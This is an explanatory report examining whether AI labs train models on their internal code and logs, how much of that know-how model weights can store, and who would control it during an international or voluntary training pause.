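# AI Models Trained on Frontier Labs' Internal Code and Records: What Know-How They Hold and Who Would Control Them in a Training Pause

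## What training know-how is and where a pause would leave it

Training know-how is what a team must know to train a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. It covers the code, the settings, the recipes for the training data, the records of what went wrong, and the judgment to use them. The companies that build such models (the "labs") keep most of it private. Some of it is in employees' heads and some is in company files. If a lab trains a model on those files, some of the know-how may end up in the model too.

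Where the know-how is held would matter most during a pause in training more capable models, which labs might choose, governments might impose, or countries might agree on. A pause could last for years. Staff would leave, and a lab or regulator might seal the files. A model trained on those files could then be the fullest surviving account of how to build a frontier system, and its holder would have considerable power over whether and how training resumed. This argument has several steps, some of which are easy to miss.

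### How a model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Numbers called weights, or parameters, determine its predictions. Training sets the weights, which are then stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion weights. Its file takes up 758 gigabytes, so it would fit on a portable drive.

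Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. A training program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error. The largest K2 model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage. The result is called a base model. Developers can later run the same procedure on new text, such as a company's codebase, which is called continued pretraining.

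Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through shorter training on examples that developers choose in order to shape what the model does or knows. Reinforcement learning, a related method, also changes the weights. The model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens the behavior that scored well.

A lab can train a model on its internal material (private repositories, documents, experiment and incident logs, staff chats, and transcripts of coding agents at work), or it can use retrieval, which lets the model search that material while it answers. The difference is large because retrieval does not change the model's weights, so a model that loses access to the material can no longer draw on it. From here on, "internally trained model" means a model whose weights a lab has changed by training on such material.

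### The parts of training know-how

Frontier labs publish little about their training runs, so most of the examples below come from developers who publish a lot. The leading labs probably have the same kinds of knowledge, though the details surely differ.

Code is the obvious part of training know-how, and small errors in it can waste a lot of computation. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, on 384 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of training. The model did not fit in one GPU's memory, so the code split its weight matrices between two. The two parts should have started from different random numbers, but a bug gave both the same random seed, which left their starting weights correlated. Nothing crashed, and the prediction error kept falling. About a trillion tokens in, the team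 noticed that SmolLM3 was doing worse than an older model of roughly half its size had done at the same stage. They could make this comparison only because they had kept intermediate copies of the older model. They traced the bug within a day, changed a few lines and restarted the run from the beginning.

Hyperparameters are settings people choose before a training run, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. Trying many values at full size would cost far too much, so the K2 team tried them on small models and looked for a rule. The best learning rate fell roughly with the inverse square root of the number of parameters in use, so a model four times as large needs about half the rate. The team had also planned to process 67 million tokens per step, close to the figure for an earlier model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They halved that number after small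 tests favoured the change, although the gain on text held back from training was about one per cent at best and vanished at one of the three sizes tested. The final values fit in one table, but a team building a different model would need the rule and the tests behind them.

The data mixture is the share of each kind of text in the training data, and small tests can be misleading about which mixture will work best in a large model. The *K2-Horizon* team compared three mixtures. In trial runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the mixture richest in instructions and worked answers scored best, averaging 40.5 over 13 benchmarks, and the one richest in web text scored worst, at 36.6. The team then fitted curves to 33 small models for each mixture and extrapolated to 31 billion parameters. The curves predicted the reverse order, with the web-heavy mixture at 57.4 and the instruction-heavy one at 55.1,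 and the team chose the web-heavy mixture. A newcomer with only the trial scores would have picked the instruction-heavy one. The reversal is still a forecast, because nobody trained the losing mixtures at full size.

Training know-how also includes records of runs, or stretches of runs, that failed. While pretraining its largest model, the K2 team went back to an earlier saved copy 40 times, mostly after a sudden jump in the error. In the first of two phases, 184 of the 267 jumps fell on stretches that the team later discarded. Those stretches contributed nothing to the finished weights, and only the logs record them. Most developers do not release such logs. Hugging Face complains that published research shows what worked but leaves out many of the decisions along the way.

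Hardware and software faults also interrupt large runs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 38,236 failures with a clear error signal and 5,948 without one over three months at the Chinese company. In one case without a clear signal, some GPUs returned wrong results for a particular type of number, and engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines. Engineers often cannot identify the cause from the symptom alone. Of 62 illegal memory accesses in one month of large jobs, 41 came from engineers' own code and 21 from the infrastructure under it.

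Judgment about what to do next is the hardest part to write down. At one point in the largest K2 run, the error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run repeatedly restarted from the last saved copy and failed again at almost the same step. Going back about 3,500 steps got the run past that point, but the problem recurred a little later, and the run restarted from a single copy more than forty times before another rollback got it through. The team deliberately did not program a limit on such loops, so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer to decide how far back to go.

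Teams draw on experience to make these decisions. When SmolLM3's error curve looked oddly jagged, remembering a shuffling bug from years earlier led the team to the cause. Hugging Face says that teams learn training by doing it, and that those who train more often get better faster. Some of what they learn is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people can use without being able to put it into words.

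OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much of this still depended on people at one frontier lab in September 2026. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the company's coding agents wrote, and staff set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Agents had taken on more of the troubleshooting, and colleagues reported that they excelled at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure. Posts to one of the main help channels had declined, and one team had stopped holding office hours. Advice that colleagues used to give each other is presumably now in agent transcripts, though OpenAI does not report this.

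### People, archives and models

Three carriers could bring this know-how through a pause.

People hold the judgment and can use it as soon as they have computers. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. But people retire, forget and fall out of practice, and they pass on what they know slowly, through teaching or shared work. A rival can also hire them, and they will still remember what they learned even if a confidentiality agreement restricts what they can tell others.

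Here, an archive means a lab's original internal files in readable and searchable form. It is exact and easy to copy. The K2 team has published most of its archive, including 17 code repositories, the logs of 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of training data. A lab that prefers secrecy can encrypt its archive, and a regulator could seal it. Files are also lost routinely. The K2 team, for example, deletes most intermediate copies of a model during a run to save disk space. The files that remain are of little use to someone who cannot interpret them, and whole processes are sometimes forgotten. By 2000 the United States no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a classified material in its nuclear warheads, and its nuclear security agency spent five years and $92 million working out the process again.

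Training a model takes know-how, but the model does not necessarily contain it. Someone who holds the weights can see the design, such as the number of layers, but not the discarded runs or the reasons for the learning rate. The weights hold that information only if the lab trained the model on text about it. If it did, a single copy of the weights is enough to preserve the know-how, and deletion works only if it reaches every copy. Locking the know-how away requires custody of the weights, meaning physical and legal control over where they are stored and who may run or copy them. Unlike a document, a model can't be read directly. Someone has to run it, which for the largest K2 model takes a server with several GPUs, and then ask the right questions.

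### What a pause would stop

Partial pauses have already happened. OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer of 2026, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. The broader proposals would bind every lab in one or more countries.

The simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which would keep existing models available to the public. The group expects the ban to be incomplete, because companies might generate training data early and store it for later, and engineers would keep finding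 ways to run models more cheaply. Read strictly, this customers-only rule would also stop a lab from running an unreleased model for its own researchers, though the lab would still have the model file.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training goes ahead only in audited clusters. The world's stock of computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project could reach the frozen frontier. In one calculation, the trailing country's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. If hardware becomes easier to get, know-how would make up more of what a violator still lacked. Over five years, many of the people who ran the last big training runs could also move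 on.

Models that already exist are a separate problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training from restrictions on inference (running a trained model) and on post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). It argues that once dangerous models exist, limits on training become less relevant and governance has to turn to inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that concentrates on preventing training, but adds that AI able to automate much of AI development would also call for controls on inference, which would be more invasive.

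By default, a pause stops new training and leaves trained models where they are. It would not normally require labs to empty their archives or restrict their staff's movements, though a particular agreement could add rules for both.

### The argument in five premises

The case for treating internally trained models as a special problem in a pause rests on five premises.

1. **Labs train models on internal material.** This is a claim about weights. A model that only searches a lab's files does not count.
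2. **The weights retain it.** A model might pick up a lab's coding style and little else. The premise requires more than that: particular settings, incidents and decisions have to survive in the weights.
3. **Someone can get it out in usable form.** That could mean reproduced code, correct answers about past runs, or competent help with a new one. In a pause, the person asking might have no original files to check the answers against.
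4. **What comes out is more complete than what any employee or archive offers.** The comparison has to cover every part of training know-how, judgment included. It also has two rivals to beat, since an employee may know one area in depth while an archive keeps the exact text.
5. **Whoever controls the model in a pause therefore controls the know-how.** "Controls" has to mean being able to keep the know-how from others as well as being able to use it.

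## Which models count as internal, and what labs are known to have trained

The first premise, that labs train models on internal material, is hard to check because news reports and company posts use "internal model" for several different things, some of them irrelevant to what would survive a pause.

One simple way to distinguish AI models by how they got a lab's internal information is to ask what they could still answer if the lab deleted the files. Suppose a training run failed last spring because of a bad setting, and an engineer described the failure in an incident log. If the lab deleted the log and every other file that mentions the failure, some models could still tell a new employee what happened, and others could not.

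Deleting a log does not change a model's weights, so an internally trained model might still answer questions about the log's contents. A general model that relied on retrieval could not, even if it could have quoted the log word for word the day before.

A general model trained partly on employees' work is harder to classify. Staff at AI companies write sample answers and grade outputs, and software sometimes records how they use their computers. After the deletion, the model would retain what it learned from this work, which might be how to fill in a spreadsheet. It would contain information about the failed run only if somebody's recorded work included it. Such a model supports the first premise if the work consists of real code, documents or chats, but not if employees were writing exercises for it.

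"Unreleased" only describes who can use a model. A lab may keep a model to itself because it is unfinished, dangerous or expensive to run, and may have trained it only on public text. Nobody can apply the deletion test to a model until they find out what it was trained on. These categories also overlap, since a company can train a model on its own code, keep it unreleased and give it a search tool.

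A lab could approximate the test by disconnecting a model from the company network and questioning it, although a right answer might come from a leak or a conference talk in the model's public training data. Outsiders can't run the test, so they have to rely on what companies and journalists have published.

### Google's coding models

In *Large sequence models for software development activities*, Google researchers Maniatis and Tarlow (2023) described DIDACT (Dynamic Integrated Developer ACTivity), a method for training models on the company's engineering records. For decades, Google's engineering tools had logged every operation on its code, including intermediate steps such as edits, failed builds, reviewers' objections and corrections. The team turned these logs into training examples, each with a state (the code as it stood), an intent (such as a compiler error or a reviewer's comment)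 and an action (what the engineer did in response). The model learned to produce the action from the state and intent.

Google deployed three DIDACT tools internally, including one that addressed reviewers' comments and one that repaired broken builds. Thousands of its developers gave feedback. Logs like these record more of an engineer's judgment than finished code does, because they pair a problem with what the engineer did next. The decisions are small, though. In one demonstration, a developer deletes a parameter from a function, and the model then corrects the function's description and a statement elsewhere in the code.

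A year later, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that Google was still training on these logs and also tuned its code-completion models on records of which suggestions engineers had accepted, rejected or corrected. By then, AI completions supplied half the characters in new code, excluding pasted text. Google planned to combine its Gemini models with the DIDACT data. Both posts are first-hand accounts of internally trained models. If Google erased the logs, the weights would still hold whatever habits the models had learned from them. Neither post breaks the logs down by project, so it is unclear how much of the material concerned AI.

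The evidence on Goose, a model for Google employees, comes from leaked documents. Langley (2024), in *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose'*, reported that it was a descendant of Gemini trained on "25 years of engineering expertise at Google". This slogan could cover anything from the whole codebase to a selection of it. Goose could answer questions about Google's own technologies and write code for its internal systems. It could take in 28,000 tokens at a time, perhaps a few thousand lines of code. Most of its information about those systems must therefore have come from its weights or from a search tool, and Langley does not mention a search tool.

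Google appears to have kept pursuing models trained on its own code. In April 2026, Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) relayed a report by the technology publication The Information, which cited unnamed people with knowledge of the plans. According to the report, Google had formed a "strike team" to improve its coding models and planned to train models on its private codebase specifically for internal use. Google reportedly can't release models trained on that code.

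Two other outlets retold the same report but gave different reasons why Google can't release the models. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* attributed it to Google's codebase, which looks very different from the public code that general coding agents learn from. heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* attributed it to the trade secrets in the models. If the models are just too unusual to be useful elsewhere, Google's caution isn't evidence of what they retain from their training data. If the reason is trade secrets, someone at Google presumably thinks outsiders could extract them from a model, which would be some evidence for the second and third premises too. All three accounts go back to one report, so they count as one source.

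### Employee data at Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft has about 100,000 software engineers. In May 2026 The Information reported that the company's leaders thought they could develop coding models from the private code those engineers had written and were still writing. Such a model would be the same kind as Google's, but the report does not establish that Microsoft had trained one.

According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta was installing software on US employees' computers that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative. It told staff that AI models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus. A spokesperson quoted by Tech Brew said that agents meant for everyday computer tasks needed real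 examples of people doing them.

Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the programme. Washenko (2026) reported on June 22, in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, that Meta had paused it after it emerged that the whole company could access sensitive data. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that it was still suspended in September. Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings.

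If it did, the result would be a general model trained partly on employees' work. Even without the recordings, the model would retain what it had learned about how people navigate menus. The recordings could also have included some training know-how, because a snapshot of a researcher's screen might show a settings file or an error curve. But Meta was not looking for that, and a few such images would probably teach a model very little.

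The broadest plan is for Grok, the model from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In August 2026 Elon Musk told SpaceX staff that the company would train Grok on the "sum total" of its information, including employees' work (Hong, 2026, *It will inherit your thoughts*). Taken literally, that would include records of how xAI trains Grok as well as rocket designs. In May, The Information had already included xAI, along with Microsoft and Meta, in a report on how companies get training data from their employees. SpaceX has not fully disclosed which data it will use or how it will handle them, and outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the plan it has carried out.

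### OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known report about OpenAI's use of its own files concerns how its security team looks for the source of leaks to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relayed one unnamed person's account that the team gives the text of a news story to a custom ChatGPT with access to internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The system finds files or channels that contain the same information and shows who had access to them.

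The tool appears to use retrieval. It has to point to particular files and list the people who could open them, and model weights are poorly suited to storing access lists that change all the time. If OpenAI deleted the messages, the tool would have nothing to match the article against. The Decoder suggests that the tool may be a data-analysis agent that OpenAI's engineers have publicly described, which can also draw on Slack messages and Google Docs. Nobody has reported what makes this version special. OpenAI could also have fine-tuned it on internal text, but the report contains no sign of that.

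OpenAI also measures how well its base models predict its private code and tests models on its own bugs and pull requests (proposed code changes), but neither changes the models' weights.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. Its Claude models can read and reply to messages in a company's staff chat. When Anthropic's own staff use Claude this way, that is also retrieval, unless Anthropic later trains a model on the conversations.

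### What the labs disclose

European Union law requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of the training content, and enforcement began in August 2026. The official template covers public datasets, licensed data, other private data from third parties, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic (AI-generated) data and any other sources. A lab's own code and incident logs would belong under other sources, since they fit none of the named categories.

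Microsoft answered No to that question in its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which covers a reasoning model released in June. The code it lists comes from public repositories on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site. If the filing is complete, Microsoft did not train this model on its engineers' private code, whatever its leaders planned for other models.

OpenAI answered Yes. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve its models on a wide variety of tasks. The example given is work with experienced professionals on data representing real-world office tasks, which sounds like exercises written for training. OpenAI does not mention its own repositories, chats or logs. The company says it may train on people's use of Codex, its coding agent, subject to their privacy settings. It is unclear whether that includes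 sessions by OpenAI's own engineers, which would be full of internal code.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* raises a similar question. It lists, among other sources, information that OpenAI's "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The researchers may well be OpenAI employees, and they could be providing anything from graded answers to experiment notes. OpenAI had used the same wording in the system card (a published safety and capability report) for two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades developers on openness, and its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for that description. The first 20 questions are all about data, and OpenAI scored only one point on them, for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out.

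Anthropic is just as brief about its training data. Its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. A private dataset could be a licensed newspaper archive or Anthropic's own codebase. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the EU filing for Claude Opus 5, seems little more detailed. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin concluded in its review, *Claude Opus 5*, that Anthropic mostly describes its training data at a high level, and that the only dataset it describes individually is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

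Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that Google left three of the six questions about named sources unanswered in its filing for Gemini 3 Pro. Meta, OpenAI and xAI answered Yes to all six in theirs. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but whose summaries the reviewers could not find, including 14 from Google.

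If these filings don't mention internal material, that is only weak evidence that a lab didn't train on it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries are meant to help rightsholders learn what content companies used, which isn't a concern with a lab's own files. The Commission also designed the template to protect trade secrets, Maynard notes, and nobody has audited the answers. The summaries are for models that companies put on the EU market, so a staff-only model like Goose would probably never need one.

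### Two hard cases

A lab could take an old bug from its own codebase, restore the code to its broken state and ask a model to fix it. Automatic tests would score each attempt, and the lab would use the scores for reinforcement learning. This would train the model on what it writes after reading the code, whereas pretraining would teach it to predict the code itself. Microsoft has similarly used logs of people's conversations with Copilot, its consumer chatbot, as inputs for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but it did not fine-tune the model to imitate the logged replies.

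The bug-fixing model counts as internally trained because the lab used internal material to change its weights. If the lab then deleted the codebase, the model could retain some of the lab's judgment but few of its records. It would probably still be good at finding the kinds of bugs that the lab's engineers tend to make. It might reproduce the names of functions that had come up thousands of times, but it would be unlikely to reproduce whole files, and it would have no information about incidents that were never turned into tasks.

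Distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), is the other difficult case. Google might, for instance, train a public Gemini model on solutions written by its private coding model, without training the Gemini model on the codebase itself. If Google then deleted both the codebase and the teacher, the know-how left in the student would depend on what the teacher had been asked to write. Solutions to public programming exercises would pass on skill and perhaps some habits of style, while code for Google's internal systems would pass on facts about those systems. So the student counts as internally trained only if the teacher's answers contained internal material, which outsiders can rarely check.

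Labs already use internal models to help train other models. The Decoder reported that Google's internally trained models could help it build better public models. Microsoft used unreleased versions of its own MAI text models as teachers for mathematics, science and software engineering, so the teachers may have learned from much the same data as the released model. OpenAI used "specialized internal and third-party models" to generate examples for coding and reasoning, among other things, and did not describe what those models had been trained on. A company could answer every question in the EU template truthfully and still release a model with traces of its internal files.

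### Product code and training know-how

The internal code used to train a model might include a lot of advertising software and nothing about how to train a frontier model. Google keeps the code for all its tools and systems in a single repository, according to Maniatis and Tarlow. Most of it presumably runs products such as search, maps and email. The repository may also hold some of the code that trains Gemini, and the software that manages the data centres a training run depends on. But Google might restrict access to the code for its most sensitive AI projects, and it has not said whether that code was in the training data.

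Even a full set of training code would hold only part of the know-how. The logs that Chandra and Tabachnyk describe consist of edits, builds, reviews and the like. Logs like these would have captured the fix for SmolLM3's random-seed bug but not the comparison that exposed the problem. That comparison was in the experiment records, and neither of Google's posts mentions training on such records.

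None of the other cases clearly involves a model trained on frontier training know-how either. Microsoft's engineers mostly write ordinary product software, and Meta wanted data on the use of menus and keyboard shortcuts. Musk's plan would cover xAI's training records only if he meant "sum total" literally. OpenAI's documents and staff chats surely contain a lot of frontier training know-how, but the reports describe a model that reads them, not one trained on them.

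According to The Decoder, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees that better coding skills are a step towards AI that can improve itself and could eventually automate much of what AI researchers do. A company with that goal has good reason to train on experiment logs and research discussions as well as code. This makes it more likely that some lab has done so, but it isn't evidence that any particular lab has.

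### Verdict on the first premise

| Lab | Trained a model on internal material? | Best evidence | Records of frontier training included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Posts by its own staff (Maniatis and Tarlow; Chandra and Tabachnyk) | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Its leaders thought it possible; its filing for MAI-Thinking-1 points to no for that model | Press report (The Information) and its own unaudited filing | No sign of it |
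| Meta | Collected the data; any use in training is unconfirmed | Press reports (Business Standard) | Only by accident, if at all |
| xAI | Announced a plan | Musk's remarks to staff (Hong) | Possibly, if the plan is literal |
| OpenAI | Not shown; the reported leak-tracing tool appears to use retrieval | One unnamed person (The Decoder) and vague filings | Not shown |
| Anthropic | Not shown | Vague filings (Anthropic) | Not shown |

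Google has trained a model on its internal engineering material. The other five labs plausibly have too, but this is unproven. The argument about a pause depends on a stronger claim, that a lab has trained a model on the code, experiments and failures behind frontier training runs. No lab has publicly confirmed doing this, but labs disclose so little that their silence is only weak evidence that no such model exists. They have the records and a clear motive to use them, so it would not be surprising if at least one already had.

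## How much of a codebase a model's weights can store and give back

Training on a lab's files changes a model's weights, but the weights may not preserve what the files contain. No lab has published a test of what its internally trained models retain. A rough estimate is still possible because researchers have measured how much arbitrary information a model can hold and how well models repeat text they were trained on, and OpenAI has measured how predictable its own code is.

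### How training writes text into weights

A settings file might contain a line that sets the learning rate to 0.00022. When training reaches the number, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it might give the correct one 2 per cent. The training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made the correct token more likely, and moves the weight a tiny distance in that direction. If the same line came up again immediately, the model would give the correct token a little more than 2 per cent.

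Training on the line changes billions of weights, so no single weight stores it. Later text changes the same weights again for unrelated reasons, which may strengthen or weaken the model's memory of the line. If the line appears often enough in training, the probability the model assigns to the number approaches 100 per cent, and the model will then produce the number whenever it receives the preceding text.

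Some tokens change the weights much more than others during training. If the model already gave a token a 99 per cent probability, training on it changes the weights very little. Much of a codebase consists of tokens like that, such as closing brackets and variable names that appeared two lines earlier. A model that is good at code predicts them correctly even in files that were never in its training data, because they follow from general patterns. It only has to memorise what those patterns don't determine, like the 0.00022. A model therefore has less of a particular codebase left to memorise if it already predicts code well.

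Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, turned this idea into a measurement. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because predictable tokens take fewer bits to record. They define what a model has memorised about a text as a difference between two compressed lengths:

memorised bits = (length using a reference model) − (length using the reference model and the trained model together)

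The reference model is used to account for general patterns. In the experiments on ordinary text, it was usually a larger model trained on far more data. If the reference model compresses a function to 500 bits, and using the trained model as well reduces that to 80, the trained model's weights hold 420 bits about that function. The answer to a simple sum would count as zero bits, since the reference model predicts it just as well.

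### OpenAI's measurements on its own code

Log-perplexity is a model's average prediction error per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it: look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the formula is

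log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A token to which the model assigned a probability of 90 per cent adds 0.11 nats to the sum, and one assigned 0.1 per cent adds 6.9 nats. Developers also call this measure the pretraining loss.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that AI developers should compare their models by this number and use it in shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' summary of the post, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which began to produce major results in mathematics, scored about 0.76. The typical (geometric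 mean) probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent with the later model.

Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) by the Swedish news site Techkoll.

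People disagree about what the bend means. METR found no matching break in two indices of what models can do, and suggested that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, which log-perplexity does not measure. gw (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is the mundane one that OpenAI fixed long-standing pretraining problems and two years of research took effect at once. Anthropic published its own curve, on different text, in which the speed-up is less clear. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that gives models much of their skill.

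These are good reasons not to treat log-perplexity as a complete measure of ability. They matter much less for measuring storage, which depends on how many bits of the code a model fails to predict.

### Why a low score is not evidence of memorisation

OpenAI measured its models on held-out code, which it kept out of their training data. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, described the same practice in an article about GPT-4.5, saying that OpenAI deliberately left test data drawn from its internal code repository out of the training mix. A model can't have memorised a file it was never trained on, so if it predicts the file well, the file must resemble other code.

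The held-out code could resemble other OpenAI code in the training data. A lab that holds out some files may still train on the rest, and programmers copy functions from one file to another. If some of OpenAI's repositories were in the training data, the models would score a little better on the held-out code than an outsider's model could. The published numbers don't show whether this happened. To measure memorisation, OpenAI would have to compare the score on held-out files with the score on similar files from the training data.

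Even with an average error of 0.76 nats per token, a model is far from able to recite code. If it wrote out a 100-token function by sampling each token from its own probabilities, its chance of matching the original exactly would be e⁻⁷⁶, or about one in 10³³. To have an even chance, its average error on that function would have to fall to about 0.007 nats per token, roughly a hundredth of the published figure. Always picking the most likely token would improve the odds, but a model normally reaches errors that low only on text it has memorised.

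For a lot of code, a model doesn't need to reproduce the exact text. A capable model can write a different function that does the same job, which would serve a team restarting training after a pause just as well. The exact text matters when there is no way to work it out, as with a constant that somebody found by trial and error.

The series itself is also open to doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though the newsletter doubts this. It also raises the question of tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with about twice as many possible tokens. A larger vocabulary tends to pack the same code into fewer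 tokens, each harder to predict, so the average error per token can rise even if the model has not got worse. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, the series understates progress after GPT-4, where it shows little change up to GPT-5.2. The switch would not explain the drop in 2026, two years later.

For the estimate below, an error of even a factor of two in the 0.76 would make no difference.

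### How many bits a model can hold

To measure how much a model can store, researchers train it on data with no patterns, so that everything it gets right must be memorised. Morris and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence 704. They trained small models on more and more of these sequences until the total number of bits memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

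The amount these models can memorise is small compared with the space their weights take up. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, and doubling this to 32 raised the capacity only from about 3.5 bits per parameter to 3.8. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest *K2-Horizon* model could memorise about 170 gigabytes of arbitrary information, less than a quarter of its file size.

An earlier estimate, from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), was lower. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and counted how many of the facts, such as birthplaces and universities, the models had stored. No model stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. The usual figure of 2 bits is for facts with 1,000 exposures during training. With 100 exposures, storage dropped to about 1 bit per parameter, so a model's practical capacity depends on how often the training data repeats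 what the model is supposed to store.

Studies from 2026 have widened the range of estimates at both ends. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random strings of ones and zeros and measured only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. Some strings appeared far more often than others, as words do in real text, and a string counted as memorised only once the model got 90 per cent of it right. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and measured about 0.8 bits per parameter. At the high end, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier studies stopped training too early and tuned too little. They showed models each fact up to 40,000 times and searched for the best training settings at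 each model size. The number of facts a model could memorise then grew exponentially with its width, which is the length of the lists of numbers it computes with.

This last result comes from tiny models with a single layer and at most 49,920 facts. Each person, place or thing had its own entry in a table that grew with the dataset, and the headline result leaves that table out of the model's size. Exponential growth can't continue indefinitely, because a file of weights can't hold more information than it has bits. The safest reading is that the range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter given in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) may be too low for a model that trains on the same facts for an extremely long time.

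| Estimate | Material | Bits per parameter | Room in a model with a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.6 | 450 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | 2 | 250 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | 1 | 125 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 100 GB |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | 0.5 to 1 | 63 to 125 GB |

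The last column is an extrapolation. None of these capacity experiments used a model with more than about half a billion parameters.

### A billion-token codebase

Suppose a lab has a codebase of a billion tokens, or three to four gigabytes of plain text. A model that predicts the code with a loss of 0.76 nats (about 1.1 bits) per token would have to memorise only about 1.1 billion bits, or 137 megabytes, to reproduce all of it, because general patterns supply the rest. For a model like GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99 nats per token, the figure would be about 179 megabytes.

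A large model has enough capacity to store a lab's code. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 450 gigabytes, more than 3,000 times as much as the codebase requires. Even at the lowest estimate in the table, it could hold about 450 times as much as the codebase requires.

But the model also trains on much more than the codebase. If it trains on 20 trillion tokens in total, and all of them were as predictable as OpenAI's code, the unpredicted remainder would be about 2.7 terabytes, and the model has room for at most a sixth of that. The real remainder is probably larger, because ordinary prose is generally harder to predict than code. Much of the training data must therefore leave no specific trace, and a lab's code would be only 0.005 per cent of the total.

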